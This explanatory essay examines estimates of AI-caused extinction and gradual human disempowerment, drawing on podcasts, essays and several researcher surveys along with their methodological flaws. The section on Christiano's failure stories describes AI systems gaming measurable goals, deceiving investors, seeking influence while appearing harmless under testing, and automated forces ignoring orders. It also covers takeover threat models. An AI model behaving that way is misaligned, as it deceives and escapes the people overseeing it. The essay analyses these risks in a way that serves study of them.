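In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, explained how people could lose control of a state. He said Western states have needed their citizens for the last 200 or 300 years because free, educated people with secure property made countries richer and stronger in war.

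Suppose AI does nearly all the work and the fighting, and the government is funded by taxes from AI companies, so it gains little from educating its citizens. Most of them live on a state payment, and their main hope of a better life is to persuade the government to pay them more. Perhaps 30% or 40% of people have time to protest all day. Governments can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs, and they have to allow free movement so that people can get to work. Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest once these conditions no longer hold, and one that doesn't may fall behind its rivals. Elections might continue, but no candidate would be able to keep humans in charge, even though every candidate would promise to.

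Cultural changes could make this worse. In the past, groups whose customs stopped them from working or having children tended to change or die out. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval sect that rejected violence and sex. A society run by machines could adopt ideas that are bad for humans without becoming poorer or weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. People with less money have less influence over politics and culture. If it then becomes normal to think of humans as a waste of resources, governments will find it easier to cut payments to people, who will then have even less money.

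### Whether people would survive it

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the loss of influence as effectively irreversible. Workers who strike and soldiers who refuse orders have leverage only while their work is needed.

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant. Goods and services would become much cheaper, and people might live for a long time in what he calls luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come later, when land or energy became scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of virtual beings.

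Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive for long after losing power. If he is right, survival without power could be a stage before extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of the argument for gradual disempowerment. He found it easier to believe that people would squander humanity's future than that they would let themselves die. Those in charge would have little selfish reason to stop a process that left them rich and comfortable for life, but they would try much harder to coordinate against one they could see would kill them. A slow process is therefore more likely to leave survivors than to cause extinction, at least until the resources needed to keep people alive become expensive.

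### The probabilities people have given

When Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave only a total of 70% to 80% by 2100. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, and said people might not be dead. For example, they might have been forcibly uploaded as poor copies that nobody ever runs, which Greenblatt would count as death. But Duvenaud's definition might not cover a world in which people lived comfortably without power, so his figure could leave out the mildest form of disempowerment.

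Duvenaud's total also depends heavily on his values. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that are better at growing and spreading. He said his probability of doom would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought a future full of such beings was good. The remaining risk would be that a single stable power permanently imposes the wrong values.

Another co-author, David Krueger, wrote in January 2026 that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually. Krueger (2026) thought this "could be more likely than not". He gave no separate figure for the gradual route or for disempowerment that humanity survives.

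In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who moved into healthcare technology, separately estimated the chances of two routes to human extinction. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity would survive this period but gradually hand the Earth over to AI, then die out as automated industries polluted the planet, used up its resources or fought over them. The two outcomes don't overlap, so he put the chance of everyone being dead by 2050 at 85%.

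Critch thinks people are very unlikely to survive permanently without power. In his view, they must keep some economic or political power over machines to stay alive, and he puts the chance that they will at the remaining 15%. But he expected most of the gradual handover to happen between 2030 and 2040 and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Someone with his views who was asked about 2040 could therefore report a large chance that people would be alive but past the point of no return.

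In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major AI company gave a 25% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment. If the 85% includes all of the extinction risk, the chance of disempowerment with survivors is 60%. If it includes only part of that risk, the chance is higher, but at most 75%, because extinction and disempowerment with survivors cannot add up to more than 100%. On either reading, disempowerment with survivors makes up 71% to 75% of the combined chance of extinction or disempowerment.

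The researcher, whose reasoning resembled Duvenaud's, argued that competition would turn our descendants into something alien to us, that AI would speed this up, and that the main alternative was a permanent totalitarian state that prevented change. They admitted that the evidence was weaker and more speculative than governments usually require for expensive policies.

Much lower figures come from a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone, by multiplying five probabilities:

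- 90% that people build superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them
- 30% that better methods fail too
- 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss
- 80% that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone

The reviewer gave a further chance of about 8% that AI would be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two figures don't overlap, they total 10.6%, and about three-quarters of that comes from scenarios other than the usual one of misaligned AI. The 8% could include engineered diseases and AI-backed dictators, so it isn't an estimate of gradual disempowerment specifically. Both figures also combine extinction with disempowerment.

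### Would aligned AI keep working for its owners?

Davidson's main objection is that humans would still own property after they stopped earning wages, and those with capital could have AI invest it. If AI systems did not earn wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did, competition would probably push their wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone could make more copies, and governments could tax whatever was left. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

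This view is common among people who expect less drastic change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad group of experts who think humans will keep a place in the economy, even if only as owners and consumers.

Duvenaud replied to this kind of argument by citing the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings likewise lost their power while keeping their titles. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and that later British monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. The commenter thought this looked more like an ordinary AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The aristocrats also lost out to other people, who wanted wealth for themselves, so their history doesn't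 explain how owners would lose out to machines that did what they were told.

The stronger reply is that ownership depends on the state. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone living entirely on investments or government payments cannot recover so easily. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, ministers might end up approving whatever it recommended. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson wondered why the ministers wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

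Duvenaud conceded that he could not decisively rule out humans collecting a small income from the machine economy forever. People who lived on such an income but had no say in decisions would clearly be permanently disempowered without being extinct, so his concession weakens the case for extinction more than the case for disempowerment.

### Could people reverse course?

A slow process gives people time to notice. Davidson thinks society will understand the problem much better once the process has begun, and will have advanced AI to help. He finds it hard to see how a few national leaders and company heads, each with a truthful superintelligent adviser, could all fail to prevent their own loss of power.

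Duvenaud calls this kind of help the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that good advice would be enough, since many people saw the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it. Governments might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and give citizens restricted versions that would not help them organise against the state. One of his co-authors argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century before their AI took over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

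The process might also stall by itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of these gradual scenarios and notes that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment led to unrest that stopped companies from building data centres, people might keep their power.

These objections lower the probability of gradual disempowerment, but it is hard to say by how much. They are strongest in a world with a few powerful decision-makers and trustworthy AI. In Davidson's strongest case for gradual disempowerment, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and people prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. He found this case coherent but thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

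### Would it be a loss if people agreed to it?

People might willingly hand over power because AI governed better than they did. Wiblin suggested that machines might pursue something objectively valuable, or have experiences and preferences that mattered in their own right. A future without human control could then be good, even if no human had chosen it.

Duvenaud answered that people don't need to settle this question in advance, because if they keep control, they can decide later to create such a future. If they lose control, they have to hope that competition happens to produce it. He thought it would be very surprising if the best possible world required existing humans to die or have a terrible time.

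His answer is a good reason to avoid an accidental, irreversible handover. It is a weaker reason to avoid a deliberate one, because people who choose to hand over power after careful thought are using the control he wants them to keep.

### Why takeover estimates leave this out

Carlsmith's and Greenblatt's estimates cover only AI that gains power against its developers' intentions. In a purely gradual case, companies and governments legally hand over decisions, one at a time, to systems that may be doing what their operators asked. Some of these cases may fall within the 15% that Christiano gave to other failures.

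Gradual disempowerment can also end in a takeover. Duvenaud thinks that in the most likely future, people gradually lose touch with the state and the army becomes largely automated, and then a coup or a misaligned AI quickly completes the disempowerment. A takeover estimate would already include the cases that end with misaligned AI in charge, so adding Duvenaud's 70% to 80% to it would count those cases twice. Critch avoided this by counting gradual disempowerment only where no earlier loss of control had led to extinction.

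## Surveys of AI safety researchers in 2020 and 2021: which failures they expected

Most of the figures so far are one person's guess. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations. They received 75 responses (56%) and published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

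In the main part of the survey, respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". These probabilities therefore don't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

The survey used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if different decisions about AI would have avoided it. The definition explicitly included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

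### Christiano's two failure stories

Two of the five scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes what might happen if people deploy AI widely without solving alignment. Christiano thought these scenarios were more realistic than the usual story of one malicious system that surprises its creators.

Part 1, "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a system to win someone's vote than to help them work out whom to vote for, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI makes more of society's decisions, the police might keep complaints down by hiding their failures and manipulating citizens. Investors might try to use their profits to change the world and fail, while their AI advisers convince them they are succeeding.

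For a while people notice these problems and patch them. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so AI takes it over, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. People do get richer for a time, and they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. This loss of control happens because people gave AI the wrong goals, whereas the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if AI did what its operators wanted.

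Part 2, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system seeking influence would perform well to gain more of it. Testing for good behaviour could make this worse by rewarding systems for seeming nice. The systems would stay useful and apparently harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start a chain of failures that left the systems in control.

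Christiano expected this to cause a lot of obvious destruction, but he also described a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. He did not say in either part that everyone would die.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, pointed out that Part 1 does not involve AI directly causing extinction, so it is an existential risk only if humanity gets permanently stuck in the worse world. He thought competition, lobbying by those who profit and real uncertainty about whether things were going badly could delay a correction. Humanity's dependence on the AI systems, and the systems' resistance to being changed, could then make the situation permanent. One of his historical comparisons was the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them. Trade with the British made the Māori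 better off at first, but they lost much of their control over their future. Because the Māori survived, the comparison fits disempowerment better than extinction.

Some readers doubted that people would survive Part 1 for long. A commenter on Clarke's article argued that almost any simple goal, pursued hard enough, leaves no room for humans as we know them. For example, an AI told to reduce crime might end up rewiring everyone's brain. The commenter allowed that decades could pass first.

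In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, another commenter complained that the post had led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano replied that in the Part 1 scenario, people could probably build AI that avoided killing anyone in the short term. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon, perhaps about a year later. If so, Part 1 describes how people lose power but gives little indication of how long they live afterwards.

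### The five scenarios and who survives them

The table paraphrases the survey's descriptions. The last column gives the average probability, assuming a catastrophe had occurred.

| Scenario | What happens | Do people survive? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value | Left open | 16% |
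| *What failure looks like*, Part 2 | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically. Humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future | Either | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and we permanently lose some influence, without either scenario above occurring | Implied | 18% |
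| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes an existential catastrophe through deliberate human actions | Left open | 15% to 18% |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI and causes an existential catastrophe, other than in a war of the kind above | Left open | 15% to 18% |
| Other | Anything else | Left open | 25% |

None of the scenarios requires extinction, and only Part 1 implies survivors, since extinction would take away more than "some" of people's influence. Losing "some" influence is weaker than permanent disempowerment, but respondents were already assuming an existential catastrophe, so they presumably had a drastic loss in mind.

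The means add up to more than 100%. This may be because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so a slightly different group may have answered for each one.

### What the researchers answered

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were similar, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Most of the other scenarios respondents described had no public write-up.

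Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers for Superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%. Answers for that scenario differed from the mean by 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

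Respondents reported low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

The median total for Superintelligence and the two parts of *What failure looks like* was 50%, so roughly half of the expected catastrophes involved misaligned AI gaining control of the future. Adding the three separate medians would give only 30% to 37.5%, because medians do not generally sum to the median of the total. Respondents assigned the rest to war, misuse and "other", although some used "other" for variations on the first three scenarios.

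According to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), respondents who worked on policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while those who worked on technical problems worried slightly more about alignment failures.

### How much of the risk leaves survivors?

The 18% for Part 1 is the natural starting point for estimating the share of outcomes without extinction. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out cases where people survive one of the other scenarios. It could still be too high, because people might die out after losing control.

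Greenblatt later guessed that people would survive three-quarters of takeovers in general. If that rate holds for the catastrophes under Superintelligence and Part 2, those two scenarios add 24 points to the 18, and the share rises to 42%. At the sceptical reader's survival rate of 15%, they add only about 5 points, for a share of 23%. Neither total includes survivors of the war, misuse and "other" scenarios, which make up about half of the probability. Some of those survivors would not count anyway, such as people living under a human dictator.

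These sums combine guesses made five years apart about differently defined events, so they are only illustrations. The survey can't narrow the range further, because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett never asked whether people would still be alive. Part 2 puts extinction and the loss of all influence in the same option.

The scenarios also overlap. Christiano wrote that the world of Part 1 could quickly turn into that of Part 2, and several respondents noted that the options were not mutually exclusive. When a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* tried to use the results to compare research priorities, one of its authors advised against it, citing the overlap and the respondents' uncertainty.

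Another problem with the survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI came up in the LessWrong discussion. If nobody builds advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war that year ruins humanity's future, the definition counts this as a catastrophe due to AI, provided a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war. The authors had intended this but admitted they should have made it clearer. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases.

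On a separate question about the overall risk, the median answer was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5% within 50 years. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the median overall risk (10%) by the average probability that a catastrophe would be of the Part 1 kind (18%) gives about a 2% chance of a Part 1 catastrophe, though perhaps no respondent held both views.

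In his summary, Alexander took the 10% to mean that most people in the field gave a low probability to unaligned AI causing human extinction. But the 10% also covered futures with survivors, as well as wars and misuse, so the median for extinction alone would probably have been lower. One of the survey's authors later said that people often skip the clarifications, and that some respondents might also have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction".

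### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger ran a shorter survey in May 2021, soon after arguing that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers tend to be very pessimistic about AI. He sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports that 44 of them answered, or about 38%.

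Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

- Question 1: "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- Question 2: "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived.

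| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: too little safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| Question 2: AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |

Neither question mentions extinction or disempowerment, but either outcome could make the future drastically less valuable. If AI systems seized power against their developers' wishes but kept everyone alive in a small corner of the universe, a respondent could count that under Question 2, just like extinction. The scenario in Part 1 of *What failure looks like* would also count. Disempowerment by AI that did exactly what its operators asked would not count under Question 2, but it might count under Question 1 if better research could have prevented it.

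The wording also covers futures in which people keep both their lives and their power. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained that "drastically less" could describe either a ruined world or a wonderful one that might have been far better. The 20% was a compromise between the two readings, and the respondent would have given a lower number for ruin alone. Another respondent answered 50% to Question 2, but included worlds where nobody ever builds advanced AI and people miss the excellent future it might have brought. On a narrower reading, this respondent's answer was about 15%.

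Respondents also had very different disasters in mind. One who answered 98% and 96% to the two questions wrote about "instant death" and machines making paperclips. Another, who answered 50% to both, worried that everyone might end up taking a happiness drug and living contentedly as monks. The averages combine such answers, and without a question about extinction, the probability of extinction can't be subtracted from them.

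Bensinger also did not say how large a loss counted as drastic. He said in discussion that he would call the loss of 10% of the reachable galaxies an existential catastrophe, a much lower threshold than Ord's. People could lose that much and still fully control the rest. He had left the threshold vague because he thought AGI failures would usually destroy nearly all of the future's value, but he said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

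### Did selection and anchoring raise the numbers?

Bensinger's results were higher than most published estimates and those of the 2020 survey. The mean in the 2020 survey was 23%, compared with about 40% for his second question. This is odd, because the 2020 question also covered war and misuse and so should have produced higher estimates.

Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. Those who had followed his argument on the forum might have anchored on the numbers in it, or felt some pressure to agree with him, since they knew he thought the risk was high. His employer, MIRI, might also have affected the results. Its staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation, compared with about 2% in the 2020 survey, and their mean answer to Question 2 was 80%.

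He found little sign that MIRI staff had been more likely to reply than others, since they were also about 15% of the people he had contacted. Excluding MIRI staff and respondents who gave no affiliation lowered the mean for Question 2 to about 28% and the median to 26%. That median is still well above the 2020 survey's 10%, so the MIRI responses explain only part of the gap.

Bensinger suggested that the 2020 survey might have had the opposite bias. Respondents chose from a list of probabilities starting at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. He thought this made low answers look normal. One of that survey's authors attributed the difference to a mixture of wording, chance and the effects Bensinger had listed. With 44 respondents in one survey and 75 in the other, no stronger conclusion seems possible.

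A commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* wondered whether the people who gave the highest answers had misread the questions and assumed that alignment had already failed. Another replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did think the risk was that high. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put the risk in Question 1 above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did.

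Both surveys record what small groups thought before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and opinions were already changing. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since entering the field. A February 2026 survey of a similar community found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but its question differed from those in the earlier surveys. Researchers still have no agreed list of ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing review of the proposed scenarios by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, aims to find out where researchers disagree and to work towards a consensus.

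## The AI Impacts survey and its question about extinction or disempowerment

The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to people who work on the risks of AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, a much larger population in which few specialise in safety. Its 2023 survey is the source of a widely reported 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts did not ask about extinction separately, so the answers don't show how much of that 5% is for futures in which people survive.

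### Where the phrase comes from

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median respondent gave it 5%.

That answer was hard to interpret, because extinction was only an example. Some respondents might have had mass unemployment or a surveillance state in mind. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the question seemed, in retrospect, ambiguous about how bad the outcome had to be, so she added two questions that year containing the longer phrase. Their median answers were 5% and 10%. She concluded that respondents to the old question had not simply been exaggerating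 lesser disasters.

Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer critics. In it, she explained that she worded the question to cover more than extinction because she was interested in any future that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive.

The word "similarly" limits the second half of the phrase to disempowerment that is about as permanent and severe as extinction. A respondent who imagines people living comfortably under AI rule might leave that future out because it is much less severe than extinction. Another might include it because humanity could never regain control. The pooled answers may therefore exclude some of the milder futures that count as permanent disempowerment under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition.

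### The 2023 survey

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but only 311 answered one of the new questions. For the next survey, AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed 20,066 researchers in October 2023, as they describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining 18,459 people replied. Each respondent could claim $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, because a pilot had shown that people responded more often when AI Impacts paid them.

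To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. For extinction or disempowerment they used three versions, and nobody saw more than one:

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
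| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Depending on the version, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. Grace and colleagues at one point describe these respondents as having given more than 10%, but that can't be right for the 51.4% figure. No version had a median above 10%, so at most half of the respondents to any version gave more than 10%.

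Adding a 100-year deadline to the question made little difference to the answers. Either respondents expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century or they didn't think much about dates.

The answers also barely changed from 2022, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. For the version about AI advances in general, the median stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. But the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which would leave less time to prepare.

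AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared, so the 2023 answers are still the latest available.

### Why the narrower question got the higher median

In both years, the median answer to the question about inability to control AI was twice the median for the general question, and Grace called the first of these results "weirdly more". The outcome in the narrower question cannot be more probable, because the general question also covers other ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, such as deliberate misuse.

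Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests chance and the representativeness heuristic as explanations for the discrepancy.

Chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap between the medians in 2022, when each question had about 150 respondents. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if the middle of the group lies near the border between answers of 5% and 10%, a few different answers can double the median. But the same medians recurred in 2023 with 661 and 1,321 respondents. The means that year differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys.

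The representativeness heuristic is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar story. In one experiment, people rated an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake supplies a cause and makes the flood easier to picture. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise supply a cause for a catastrophe that respondents would otherwise have to invent, and make it easier to picture.

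If this is the explanation, it's unclear which median to trust. Respondents to the general question may have answered too low because they didn't think of the ways AI could go wrong, or the others may have answered too high because the story was vivid.

### What a 5% answer could mean

A respondent who answers 5% may think there is a 4.9% chance that everyone dies and a 0.1% chance that people survive without power, or the reverse. Calculating the chance that people survive without power would require subtracting the same respondent's probability for extinction alone, which AI Impacts never collected.

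The old question about five outcomes, which every respondent had to answer, can't be used to separate disempowerment from extinction. Its mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was 9%, but "extremely bad" was never limited to extinction, so the difference of about 7 percentage points between 9% and 16.2% isn't an estimate of disempowerment without extinction. Respondents were also told to assume, for the old question but not the newer ones, that machines able to outperform people at everything would exist. Both differences should make the answers to the old question higher, yet they were lower on average. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to a disaster when they have to divide 100% between it and four other outcomes.

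Grace and colleagues noticed that the old and new questions had similar medians. They took this as a sign that most of the probability people had given to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or comparable disempowerment rather than milder disasters. This inference does not show how respondents divided that probability between extinction and disempowerment.

In the FAQ, Grace says it isn't clear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction, but that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues. If the fraction is low, disempowerment without extinction could make up most of the 5%.

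Her evidence is weak, though, because she doesn't report how many people wrote such comments. Some may have been thinking of misinformation or inequality, which are too mild to belong in an answer to this question. In another part of the survey, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most people would survive under such a ruler. Some respondents may have included a permanent AI-backed dictatorship in their answers about extinction or disempowerment, although it would not disempower the species as a whole.

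Much like Greenblatt, Grace thinks the difference between extinction and equally bad forms of disempowerment is unimportant for many purposes. But she accepts that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may make people think of different causes.

### How it became a 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts was the first to describe the question about extinction or disempowerment as a question about extinction. Its page on the 2022 survey put the general question under the heading "Extinction from AI", and Grace announced the new questions as "explicitly" about human extinction. A reader commenting on Grace (2022) pointed out that she had used both "x-risk" and "extinction" in one sentence for the same phrase. Grace and colleagues headed the 2023 results "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

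Journalists left out disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the survey question that mentioned control had a median answer of 10%.

The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants gave a 5% chance to extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. That percentage covers only respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents, 58% gave such extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

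Semafor wrote of a 5% chance of an "existential threat to humanity", a phrase vague enough to include disempowerment. VentureBeat mentioned both outcomes, "human extinction or severe disempowerment", but omitted that the disempowerment had to be permanent.

More than 40% of the researchers answered 10% or higher, so a headline that gives their estimate as 5% also overstates how much they agree.

### Objections to the question

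Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes complaints from researchers AI Impacts had invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He also objected that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually be able to outperform people at everything.

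Dietterich is right that the old question with five outcomes assumes someone will build such machines. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't assume this, so someone who thinks nobody will ever build them can answer 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or the time frame. One of the three versions of the question names a general cause, the inability to control AI, and people who saw it gave higher answers, so more detail might have made the results look more alarming. But his complaint is a good reason to be careful about averaging the answers, since two people who both wrote 5% may have been estimating the chance of very different events.

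Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees, saying in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She treats them as rough estimates that should lead to more serious work, and gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been reassuring if true. Second, governments already act on guesses about the future, written down or not, when they decide whether to regulate a technology.

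Her first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of anyone's forecast. The answers show that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, even if 5% is a poor estimate of the risk.

Another worry is that people who rarely work with small probabilities might write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. In an earlier study, college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She adds that, as far as she knew, only one study had found the effect. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers,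 which is hard to explain if thinking about the subject makes people realise the probability is tiny.

Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace says this kind of work was easy to fund, so she had little incentive to please anyone. AI Impacts spent much of the money on paying respondents to make the sample more representative.

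### Did worried researchers reply more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Grace thinks this effect was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. She also worked out a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. Counting them would still leave the median at 5%.

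Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, compared with 9% for people who had thought about it a lot. The first group was unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they cared about the subject, so it is hard to argue that AI safety campaigners produced the 5% figure. The means are less reliable, since a small group of very worried people could have raised them.

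Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. The median answer was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America, so a more representative sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

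Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that senior people with full inboxes would be less likely to answer, and the figure for citations supports this. She ignored the invitation herself. But Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had little connection with people's views on advanced AI.

Mitchell also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences may have different views from the survey's respondents.

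Some people probably did refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only 12 answered, and two of them said they refused partly to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems.

### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In their view, AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They think that asking for the probability of a catastrophe chosen by the survey hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

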